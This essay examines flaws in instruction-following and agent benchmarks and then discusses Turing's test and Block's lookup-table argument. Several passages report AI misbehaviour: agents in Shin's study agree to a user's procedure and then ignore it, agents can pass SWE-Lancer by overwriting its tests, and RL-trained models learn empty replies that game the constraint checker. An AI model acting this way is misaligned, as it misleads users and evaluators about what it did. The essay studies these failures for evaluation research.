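People often add requirements as a conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF to test how models handle this. The half scored by programs has 1,245 conversations. In each, the user sends four to ten messages and states one to three IFBench constraints along the way. The model writes only the last reply, which must meet all the constraints. The researchers kept a conversation only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight tries.

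The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The average fell from 33.4% for tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Neither the length of the conversation nor how early the user stated a constraint made a detectable difference, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least over ten messages. In one failed task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to start each sentence of a poem with the last word of the one before, but it followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning with "Sea-light".

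The hardest constraint is to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models, from Claude and the open-weight families, together failed all 369 attempts. In 31 attempts each, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded four times and Gemini 3.5 Flash twice, so the task is possible. Most of the open-weight models had reasoning turned off, which is a handicap on a task that needs planning. In a separate test, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on the whole set from 22.3% to 37.6%. But the three Claude models had reasoning on and also failed every attempt.

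*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 constraints, all checked by programs. With one constraint, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they met 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints. That threshold is too high for most of the models, since 12 of the 15 fell below a 50% pass rate at three constraints or fewer. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven.

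The two studies have different results on whether adding constraints makes each constraint harder to satisfy. Vasileva found that each added constraint cut the success rate on individual constraints by about 8% of its previous value. In ComplexIF, that rate stayed roughly the same as the number of constraints rose from one to three. One possible reason is that ComplexIF includes only combinations that a strong model satisfied, which would exclude many of the hardest combinations.

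Some of the differences between models came from the test conditions. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth when Vasileva limited its output to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), because its reasoning used up much of that limit. It ranked second when the limit was 16,384 tokens. The checkers also accepted empty code blocks. When a prompt required code blocks, 82.4% of the passing responses contained empty ones, including all of those from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

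Refusals affect these scores too. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, while the Llama models refused fewer than 1% of theirs. The pass rate counts both refusals and botched attempts as failures. The difference would matter to a property manager, who can write the reply herself if the program refuses but might send a bad one without noticing.

Vasileva also included 444 impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them, because a pass required meeting both constraints. A model that pointed out the contradiction therefore got no more credit than one that ignored it. These prompts don't count towards the main scores. Vasileva used them to see which constraint the models would give up, and for this pair they always gave up the ban on the letter. τ-bench has the opposite fault, because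 an empty response to its impossible requests earns full credit. A better test would give credit for explaining why the task can't be done, though someone would have to judge the explanation.

### Instructions about the process

A checker that is given only a reply can't mark an instruction about the process that led to it. Suppose the manager tells her assistant to ring the engineer before replying to the tenant. The reply may promise a visit between 9 and 11, but that doesn't show whether the assistant made the call.

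*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies such instructions using logs of AI agents' actions. In the main example, a user tells the agent to open each file individually with a reading tool and not to use scripts or other agents. The agent agrees, then processes all fifty files in a single batch. Under the default conditions, six models followed the instruction in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it ten times out of ten but never did.

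The result varied greatly with the task and the tools. Compliance rose from 0% to about 75% when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible. When the instruction was to keep an audit trail, the models complied 97% of the time, so they don't ignore all process instructions. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

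Shin also argues that neither a person nor a machine could detect the gap from the text alone, because of the data processing inequality. This theorem from information theory implies that analysing a text can't extract information about the agent's behaviour that the text doesn't contain. But the text may contain some. Shin planted errors in the files to verify that agents had done the work, and a summary that misses an obvious planted error is evidence that the agent didn't read the file properly. Still, nine people who saw only the text recognised none of the fifteen sessions in which the agent had obeyed, so in practice a tester who cares about the process needs the log.

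According to Shin, about 75 earlier benchmarks measured results, and none measured whether an AI system followed the user's procedure. ProcBench looks like a partial exception because the model has to show every step. But those steps are also text, so a model could work out the final string some other way and then write out the steps it was supposed to take.

### What a high score supports

Dong and colleagues defend IFEval's design on the grounds that a response must meet the constraints to count as following the whole prompt. If they are right, and if we set aside the checker's false rejections, the score is an upper limit on the share of prompts a model fully followed, which for GPT-5 is 95.9%. The score sets no lower limit, because a response can meet every constraint and still ignore the request, as "Repair. Repair. Thanks." does. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a model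 fails to follow instructions than a high score is that it follows them.

Some uses depend on the form of the response. A programmer whose software can only read JSON needs a model that reliably writes JSON, and IFEval includes prompts that test this. A high score also supports modest comparisons between models. With 541 prompts, the margin of error around 95.9% is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so chance could easily explain a half-point lead over another model but is unlikely to explain a five-point lead.

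A high IFEval score gives the property manager good reason to expect replies without commas if she asks for that and little else. If she has eight constraints, she should look at results for eight constraints at once and expect them to be much worse. She will have to read some of the replies to find out whether they are useful to her tenants.

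## How well can a program that understands nothing score?

A program that ignores the prompt and always prints "AAA" scores 17.55 on IFEval. Zhou and Shbita tested it to get a *trivial baseline*, the score of a program that ignores the meaning of the instruction. They cite a score of 19.72 for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. If these are prompt-level scores, "AAA" passes about 95 of the 541 prompts and GPT-2 about 107. The margin of error on each score is about three points, so IFEval can hardly distinguish GPT-2 from a program that always prints "AAA".

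The response "AAA" passes some checks by accident. It has no commas, so it satisfies any ban on them, and it is too short to exceed a maximum number of words or sentences. Zhou and Shbita say it mostly meets constraints on length, letter frequency and keywords. The keyword checks it passes are presumably bans and upper limits, since hardly any prompt would require the keyword "AAA". It fails when a prompt asks for 400 words, four sections or an answer in Korean.

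Nobody trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, so it belongs near the bottom of the scale. A program can score 17.55 without reading anything, so the bottom is above zero, though readers may assume otherwise.

### Correcting for the baseline

A tester can rescale the scores so that the trivial program gets zero. If *s* is a system's score and *b* is the trivial baseline, both out of 100, then

$$\text{corrected score} = 100 \times \frac{s-b}{100-b}$$

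This is the earlier formula for checker errors with no false rejections and a false acceptance rate of *b*. With *b* = 17.55, GPT-2's score falls from 19.72 to about 2.6, while a score of 90 falls only to about 87.9. The high score changes little because a system that can do most prompts has few chances to pass by accident. On this model, a system that scores 90 can't do about 12 prompts in every 100 and passes about two of those by accident.

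Applying the same correction to every system doesn't change their ranking. Subtracting the accidental passes of "AAA" also doesn't help detect a reply that deliberately meets the constraints but ignores the request. For example, "Repair. Repair. Thanks." satisfies all three of the manager's constraints. The value of *b* also depends on which trivial program the tester picks, and "AAA" is a very crude one.

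### A program with 25 modules

A stronger trivial program could have one short piece of code, or module, for each of IFEval's 25 types of constraint. One module would delete commas, another would add a postscript, and another would pad the text with filler until it was long enough. If the programmer needed a separate template for each set of one to three types that a prompt can contain, she would have to write

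$$\binom{25}{1}+\binom{25}{2}+\binom{25}{3}=25+300+2{,}300=2{,}625$$

templates. But the modules can work together, so 25 of them cover most of these combinations. They just have to run in a sensible order, which might be to insert the required words and sections, pad the text to length, and then change the case and strip the commas.

Suppose a prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words, no commas and the keywords "pillow" and "caffeine". The program can print "pillow caffeine" 200 times. For the boiler instruction, it might well print "Repair. Repair. Thanks."

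This program is a thought experiment, but it could score high. If each module worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the program would pass 95% of prompts with one constraint and about 86% of those with three. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts.

Most of the difficulty is in reading the prompt. The program has to identify which constraints apply and their details, such as the number of words, the required keywords or the language. It also has to tell "at least 400 words" from "fewer than 400 words". A programmer could write search patterns for the usual phrasings, though many of them would probably fail on Dong and colleagues' rewordings. IFEval's data file also lists each prompt's constraint types and settings in machine-readable form, because the checker uses them. A program that used this list could ignore nearly all of the English in the prompt.

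It's slightly unfair to say the program understands nothing, because extracting "at least 400" from a sentence and acting on it is a small piece of instruction following. But the program ignores the rest of the request, so it would print the same 400 words whatever the topic.

Conflicting constraints limit what the modules can do. No text can be entirely in capital letters and entirely in lower case, so neither the program nor a language model can pass a prompt that requires both. Other pairs can be satisfied together but need extra code. For example, if the whole response must be in JSON, a title has to go inside one of the JSON values instead of on a line above. There are 300 pairs of constraint types to check.

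IFBench's 58 types would need new modules, but some would be easy to write. A program could pass the A-to-Z story task, which twelve models failed, every time by printing a stored list of sentences that starts "Ann ate. Bob ran.", even though the result would be a poor story.

If this program scored 86 and were used as the baseline, the corrected score of a system that scored 90 would fall from 87.9 to about 29. That figure would also be misleading, because a model that writes a good 400-word post about sleep without commas has done far more than the program, even if they get the same mark.

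### Hiding part of the question

The 25-module program reads the constraints but not the request. Researchers in language processing have tested their datasets with a similar method, the *partial-input baseline*, in which they hide part of each question from a program and see how well it still does.

Two papers from 2018 made the method well known: *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by Gururangan and colleagues, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak and colleagues. Both looked at tests of whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to answer from the second sentence alone, because a sentence like "A man is sleeping" follows from "A man naps on a bench" but contradicts "A man runs for a bus".

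Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It got 67% right on SNLI, a widely used dataset of this kind, where always giving the most common answer would get about 34%. The classifier had learned patterns in how the paid workers wrote those sentences. When asked for a contradiction, the workers often used a word like "nobody", and when asked for a sentence that followed, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Poliak and colleagues found that a similar classifier did better than always giving the most common answer on six of the ten datasets they tested.

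Gururangan and colleagues then tested full models, which saw both sentences, on only the questions their classifier got wrong. One of the best models at the time dropped from about 86% on the whole test to about 73% on these questions. The model still did far better than chance, so it had learned more than the workers' habits, but its overall score overstated its ability.

The same weakness turned up later in TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common false beliefs. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja estimated that a program following a few simple rules could get 79.6% on its multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The right answer often stands out from the others. In a question about swallowing watermelon seeds, for example, several wrong options describe something strange or unpleasant, while the right one is that the seeds pass through the digestive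 system. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that gives only two options for each question, so a program can't find the right answer by picking the option that differs from the rest.

### Doing nothing on τ-bench

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, even though tests for AI agents seem harder to pass by accident because the agent has to use tools and change something. Zhu and colleagues traced these passes to the way the test marks results.

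After each conversation, τ-bench checks whether the database of bookings is in the expected state. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's messages contain certain text. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes if the task has no required text. Such an agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

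The do-nothing agent looks even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of *k* attempts. It passes the same 19 tasks every time, so it scores 38% however large *k* is. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task would score only 24% at *k* = 4 if its attempts were independent.

Newer models have scored below 38% too. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks with the same general-purpose agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30% at its medium setting, o4-mini 18% at its high setting and DeepSeek R1 10%.

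Applying the correction with *b* = 38 lowers Claude's 54% to about 26% and GPT-5's 30% to −13%. A negative score can't be a share of tasks completed, and GPT-5 can presumably do more for a customer than a program that hangs up. The formula assumes that an agent gets the free passes whenever it can't do the task, but an agent that tries and fails may change the database and lose them.

Agents with very different abilities can also get the same overall score, and an airline choosing between them would want to know the difference. A score of 54% means passing 27 of 50 tasks. A timid agent could do that by passing all 19 tasks that require no change and 8 of the other 31, while an agent that never refuses anyone could do it by passing 27 of those 31 and none of the 19.

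Zhu and colleagues are not entirely consistent in how they classify this flaw. Their paper's introduction gives the do-nothing agent as an example of a failure of task validity. But *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the project's web page by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. As with the boiler reply, the label depends on how the task is defined. Doing nothing is enough if the task is only to leave the booking alone, but not if it is to tell the customer why there will be no refund. The second reading seems more natural, since a customer who hears nothing will call again.

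### Other benchmarks and later fixes

The audit of ten benchmarks found several other ways for a score to be badly wrong.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Customer service | An agent can recite the entire database, which includes any required text | 40% for doing so |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | 100% with no task solved |
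| KernelBench | Fast code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its size or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | The model judge accepts an empty reply when the stored answer is "N/A", and text matching ignores irrelevant additions | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Using a computer | Live websites have changed since the test came out, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

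An agent can exploit SWE-Lancer by replacing a real test with one that checks whether 1 equals 1. The tests are in a password-protected ZIP file, but the agent can list the file's contents and overwrite them without the password.

OSWorld shows that flaws in a test can also lower a system's score. An agent that can use a website may still fail because the checker searches for a button by a name that has since changed.

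Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, reported anything like a trivial baseline, which was the score of a search engine. The omission is strange because running an agent that does nothing takes almost no effort and would have exposed τ-bench's problem before its release. In his talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025), Kang, one of the audit's leaders, says that every leading AI developer has used τ-bench. In April 2026, a group at Berkeley also reported that programs can score highly on well-known agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

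Several groups have since repaired parts of τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) corrected its airline and retail tasks and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Some of the original tasks had contradictory booking rules, and others required the agent to use "the credit card" of a customer who had several. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a version with 26 of the 50 airline tasks, omitting those with faults such as wrong answer keys or travel dates in the past. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has also added outside contributors' fixes to the original tasks. Barres, who led the work on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, dates the release of those fixes to March 2026.

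These repairs may not have stopped an agent from passing by doing nothing. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes 50 airline cases from τ²-bench and keeps that benchmark's scoring rule. An agent passes if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has told the customer every required fact. An agent that does nothing therefore still passes any case where the database should stay the same and no facts are required. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but this judgement doesn't count towards the score.

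Deleting the 19 tasks would prevent unearned passes, but it would also remove the test of whether an agent refuses when it should. A better fix would be to keep them and require a log entry showing that the agent looked up the ticket.

### Capable models that barely answer

A do-nothing agent can't book a flight, but models that can answer a request well sometimes give almost no answer when they also have a constraint to satisfy. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, once answered with "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern across leading models on IFBench. All of them answered the requests well on their own, but when the prompts included constraints, the models that met the most constraints tended to give the worst answers. Artificial Analysis, a website many people use to compare models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, so its ranking wouldn't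 show this.

Training may be part of the cause. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. If the reward is the share of constraints that the checker marks as met, a useful answer gets no more reward than an empty one that meets the same constraints. Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters this way, in five configurations, and also tried a remedy called CALIF.

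| Average over five configurations | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench (out of 100) | Response quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| After training on the checker's reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| After training with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

One prompt was a request for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four names after the right symbols but defined none of them. Another was a request to explain what a piece of code does without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a reasonable explanation that also passed the checker, but after training it answered only "config".

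CALIF adds a test of whether a response looks like a plausible answer to the request. It measures this with the average log-probability per token that the original model gives to the response when it sees only the request:

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request without its constraints, *y* is the response, |*y*| is its length in tokens and π is the model before training. "Config" is an unlikely answer to a request to explain some code, so it should get a low value.

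Simply rewarding higher values made the answers worse. The smallest model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The values of these two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, normally mark the bottom and top of an acceptable range. If *v* is the share of constraints met, the reward is

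$$R(y)=\begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y)<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le \ell(y)\le \ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A response like "config" earns credit for the constraints it meets but misses the bonus. A response that is more predictable than the model's unconstrained answer earns nothing, which removes the incentive to repeat phrases.

The remedy, CALIF, keeps 7.7 of the 18 points gained in constraint satisfaction, but some of the lost points came from answers like "config". It also worked on three rubric-based benchmarks outside IFBench, where it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons. Models trained on the checker alone beat them in 14.

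Language models gave all the quality ratings, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the trained models. The judge's criteria include depth and creativity, which may favour longer answers. They also include how well the response meets the constraints, so the rating doesn't measure only how well it answers the request. It would be worth having people rate a sample before relying on the difference between 4.51 and 4.59. The fall to 2.96 is more convincing, since anyone can see that "config" doesn't explain a piece of code.

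### What a low baseline rules out

One could object that none of this discredits a high score. "AAA" gets 17.55 on IFEval and GPT-5 gets 95.9, so GPT-5 must be doing something to score higher. Also, a shortcut can exist without a particular model taking it. For example, a person could pass IFEval with the 25-module method, but most people would find it easier to write the blog post.

The objection is right about "AAA". But a trivial baseline only shows how well one program scores, and a low score may just mean that nobody tried very hard to build a better program. SNLI's baseline rose from about 34% to 67% on the same questions when researchers replaced a constant answer with a simple classifier.

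A high score and a low baseline also do not show that a model answered the requests. Yoon and colleagues examined the prompts where a model got a perfect constraint score from the checker both before and after ordinary training on the checker's reward. The average quality of the answers to those prompts fell by 1.26 points.

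## Does it matter how a correct answer was produced?

Suppose the property manager replaces her three constraints with a procedure. If the tenant's message contains the word "gas", the assistant sends letter 1. If it contains "boiler" but not "gas", he sends letter 2 with the next free date in the engineer's diary. Forty pages of rules like these follow. An assistant who follows them exactly will send the letter the manager wants whenever the pages cover the case, without having to understand the messages. He could do it in a language he can't read, by matching the shapes of the words.

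In logic, an *effective procedure* is a finite list of exact steps that someone can carry out without insight or ingenuity. Testers therefore seem to face a dilemma. Someone can complete an exactly specified task just by following instructions, but if the task is vague enough that it may take intelligence, testers can't be sure whether anyone has completed it.

### Obedience without insight

Computers excel at following exact instructions. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explains them by comparing them to human computers, the clerks who used to do long calculations by hand. The clerk works from a book of fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He has as much paper as he needs and gets a new book for each job.

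In a digital computer, a store takes the place of the paper and the book, and a control unit makes sure the machine carries out the instructions in the right order. Turing's sample instruction is to add the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The machine might hold this as the digits 6809430217, in which 17 is the code for that operation. It can carry out the instruction without representing what the numbers are for.

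A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, can translate a million lines with almost no mistakes. If we ranked systems by the share of exact instructions they carry out, compilers would beat every person and every language model, but nobody takes this as a sign that compilers are intelligent. ProcBench gives a model every step of the solution, so it tests something quite close to what a compiler does.

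### Checking an answer and finding one

An exact statement of a task often doesn't include a way to do it, although the dilemma assumes it does. For example, suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. This specification is complete and lets a checker test an answer with one multiplication, but it gives no hint about which numbers to try.

One way is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn. The twenty-third prime, 83, works, and the other factor is 97. Another way is to notice that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so that

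$$8{,}051 = 90^2-7^2=(90-7)(90+7)=83\times 97$$

Finding the factors the second way takes insight, while the first way takes only patience. Both ways give the same answer, so checking it doesn't show which one was used.

Trying every possible factor takes too long for larger numbers. If the two factors are primes of 50 digits each, there are nearly $10^{48}$ primes to try, and a computer that tried a trillion a second could need more than $10^{28}$ years, though anyone could check the answer by hand in an afternoon. Mathematicians have used insight to invent much better methods, which factor numbers of this size in hours. But those methods are also effective procedures, so a person can run them without insight.

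Formal proofs are also easy to check, and a simple way to find one is to write out every string of symbols in order of length and check each one. If a proof exists, this will eventually find it. But with 50 symbols there are about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100, and most interesting proofs are longer than that. If no proof exists, the search may never end. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no effective procedure can tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

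Brute force is sometimes enough to produce a correct answer. In a radio discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman told Turing that a routine to analyse every possible game of chess would take only an hour or two to write, but thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. It looked only some moves ahead and evaluated the positions it reached using chess knowledge from its programmers, so it didn't rely on search alone.

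So testers can specify a task exactly and still make it hard. What they learn from a correct answer depends on how much work getting from the specification to the answer takes, and on who or what did that work. The manager's three constraints take almost no work to satisfy, since "Repair. Repair. Thanks." meets all three.

### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

Turing thought that people could judge machines without knowing how they worked. He called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He thought it absurd to answer it by studying how people use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the new question is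 whether interrogators are wrong as often as before.

Using typed messages limits the test to intellectual abilities. Turing didn't want to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions can also cover almost any subject, and his examples include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The underlying reason for this approach is that we can't see into other people's minds either, yet we assume that everyone thinks. Turing called this assumption a "polite convention" and saw no reason to demand more of a machine.

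Turing also wanted to allow for machines that work even though the engineers who built them can't satisfactorily describe how, a description that fits large language models rather well.

Imitating a person is different from being correct. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. The slow mistake is better in this game because a machine that gave the right answer instantly would reveal that it was a machine.

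Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. It took about twenty-five years longer than he predicted. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, interrogators mistook GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time, and ELIZA 23% of the time.

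ELIZA is a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. According to Block, it has a ranked list of keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets one of its replies about fathers. If it finds no keyword, it may return to something the user typed earlier or use a stock line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Its author's secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. ELIZA's 23% is a trivial baseline for the Turing test and a good reason not to define intelligence by what fools people.

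### The machine that looks everything up

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a designer could in principle give a machine a stored response to every possible input, where each input includes the conversation so far. The machine would only look up each response in this "dictionary". With a good enough dictionary, it would pass Turing's test, but it wouldn't be doing what we ordinarily mean by thinking.

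Block developed this into a full argument in 1981. To give the behavioural view its best chance, he assumed that someone could define a "sensible" reply and required only the *capacity* to reply sensibly, since a paralysed person, or a clever one who pretends to be stupid, has that capacity without using it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On the behavioural view, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent.
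2. There is only a finite number of different conversations that people could type in an hour.
3. A very large team with enough time could therefore list every conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible.
4. A simple machine could use this list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds those that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.
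5. This machine has the capacity described in step 1.
6. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

It follows that the behavioural view is false, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The test doesn't have to last an hour, because the team could make a list for a test of any fixed length. The machine would fail a test longer than its list allowed for, but people have limits too. Block notes that few people could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years.

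The conclusion excludes one kind of processing but leaves open what intelligence does require. Block suggests a certain "richness" of processing, though he wishes he could say more about what that is.

The argument depends mostly on step 6. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. He looks like a genius until someone notices the copying. Block thinks our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for such cases, so he isn't redefining the word when he says that good performance can mislead.

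### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that any intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it on the list. To the objection that the same would be true of any programmed machine, Block replies that engineers could also give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems. What it then worked out would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents did most of the work of developing it.

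This suggests that it is useful to ask whether somebody had already produced a test answer for the same input. With a template letter, somebody had. When GPT-5.2 solved a SWE-bench problem by supplying a parameter that the description didn't explicitly require, somebody had probably already produced part of the answer. When a model advises a tenant whose boiler's hum keeps the baby awake, probably nobody has written that exact reply before, though the model learned from a vast number of letters by other people. So borrowed intelligence comes in degrees, and Block's machine is at one extreme.

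However, authorship can't be the whole explanation. In a footnote, Block imagines the same machine coming into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues for stricter rules about the lookup-table example. The table must be exhaustive, not a vaguely described collection of tricks. It also must not come from sentient beings who act out the responses to every possible input. That rule would exclude Block's team, who might write each reply by imagining themselves as his Aunt Bertha. Without it, a defender of Turing could say that a great deal of thought did go into every reply, before the conversation started.

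### Could the table exist?

A table that covered every possible message would be far too large to build. Consider texts of 1,000 characters, which is less than 200 words, using only 26 letters and the space. The number of such texts is

$$27^{1000}\approx 10^{1431}$$

The table would already have more rows than the observable universe has atoms (about $10^{80}$) for texts of 56 characters, the length of "My boiler is broken and the kitchen is getting very cold".

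Most of these texts are gibberish, which a table of sensible conversations could largely omit. Shannon estimated that each character of ordinary English carries about one bit, since readers can often guess the next letter. At that rate, there are still about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, plausible texts of 1,000 characters. In his own estimate, Block assumes $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation.

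| What the table has to cover | Rows |
|---|---|
| The prompts in IFEval | 541 |
| Those prompts and nine variants of each | 5,410 |
| Every text of 56 characters | About $10^{80}$ |
| Every plausible English text of 1,000 characters | About $10^{301}$ |
| Every text of 1,000 characters | About $10^{1431}$ |
| Every sensible hour-long conversation, on Block's figures | $10^{1500}$ |

Block also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, this reduces the number of conversations to $10^{750}$, which is still far too many to store.

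Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behavioural view is a claim about the concept of intelligence. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit in a space the size of a human head, and creatures as small as electrons could do the recording.

Block's example works as an objection to the Turing test if the test is a definition of thinking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often present it as a knockdown objection. But it isn't clear that Turing offered a definition. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, points out that Turing spoke only of a criterion for thinking. A criterion only has to work in the actual world, so it isn't refuted by a table that exists only in a world very unlike ours.

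Shieber (2006) similarly argues that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence if we accept statistical proof instead of logical proof, along with weak assumptions about what could physically exist. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares the test with a method from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of something she can't verify directly. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind woman that two balls differ in colour. To test this, she puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls look the same to him, he has an even chance of being right each time, and about one chance in a million of being right twenty times running. Twenty correct answers would therefore satisfy most people, though they aren't logical proof.

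A long conversation can rule out a table in much the same way. A memory that stored one bit in every cube of space a Planck length wide (about $10^{-35}$ metres) throughout the observable universe would hold roughly $10^{185}$ bits. If each character the interrogator types carries one bit of information, the table would outgrow that memory after about 600 characters, or a hundred words. If a real system keeps replying sensibly for longer than that, whatever the interrogator asks, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

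The computer scientist Hector Levesque imagined a man who can't add, sitting in a room with a book that lets him produce the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every sum would need $10^{200}$ entries and could not exist, so this one must contain a method for adding. If the man memorises that method and uses it, it is hard to deny that he has learned to add.

Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, emphasises that each extra remark multiplies the size of the table, whereas a person needs only a little more effort to keep talking. This is a reason to treat the two differently that doesn't depend on how much today's computers can store.

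The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding such a condition to the behavioural definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avoid exponentially growing search. Block replied that adding the condition concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He is right, but the concession is small. A tester can learn something about a program's insides, such as that it fits on one disk, without having a theory of how it works.

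Block also made a more practical suggestion. People in a long test get bored, misread questions and drift into free association, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. This hybrid would not be too large to build. The 25-module program from the previous section applies much the same idea to IFEval.

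Even a pure lookup table is easy to build for a fixed benchmark. Someone could write one acceptable response for each of IFEval's 541 prompts, and at 400 words each, the responses would take up less than two megabytes. If they were written to pass the checker even where it is mistaken, the table would fail only the six impossible prompts in the original set and score 98.9%, but it would have no response to any prompt outside the benchmark.

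### Can we trust the intuition?

Another reply to Block is that we shouldn't be so sure his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. Dennett has long complained that such thought experiments lead people to imagine something much simpler than the description requires. When we hear that a machine just looks up its replies, we probably picture a filing cabinet. Block's machine would have to find the right conversation among $10^{1500}$ in a few seconds, and nobody has experience with objects like that.

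Block accepts part of this. He had earlier imagined a robot controlled by an army of people, each doing one small job, and used it to argue against a rival theory of mind. The philosopher William Lycan replied that if we shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a human brain, we would see molecules bouncing around and find it absurd that this was somebody's experience. Block concedes that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to stand on their own. He therefore tries to show that the intuition about his table comes from the extreme simplicity of its processing.

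We can test this by building the table up gradually. Nobody would say that the table with 541 rows understands anything. Adding a row doesn't change how the machine works, so it is hard to see when it would start to understand. That gives Block some support, but we should be careful, because the same reasoning seems to show that no number of grains makes a heap.

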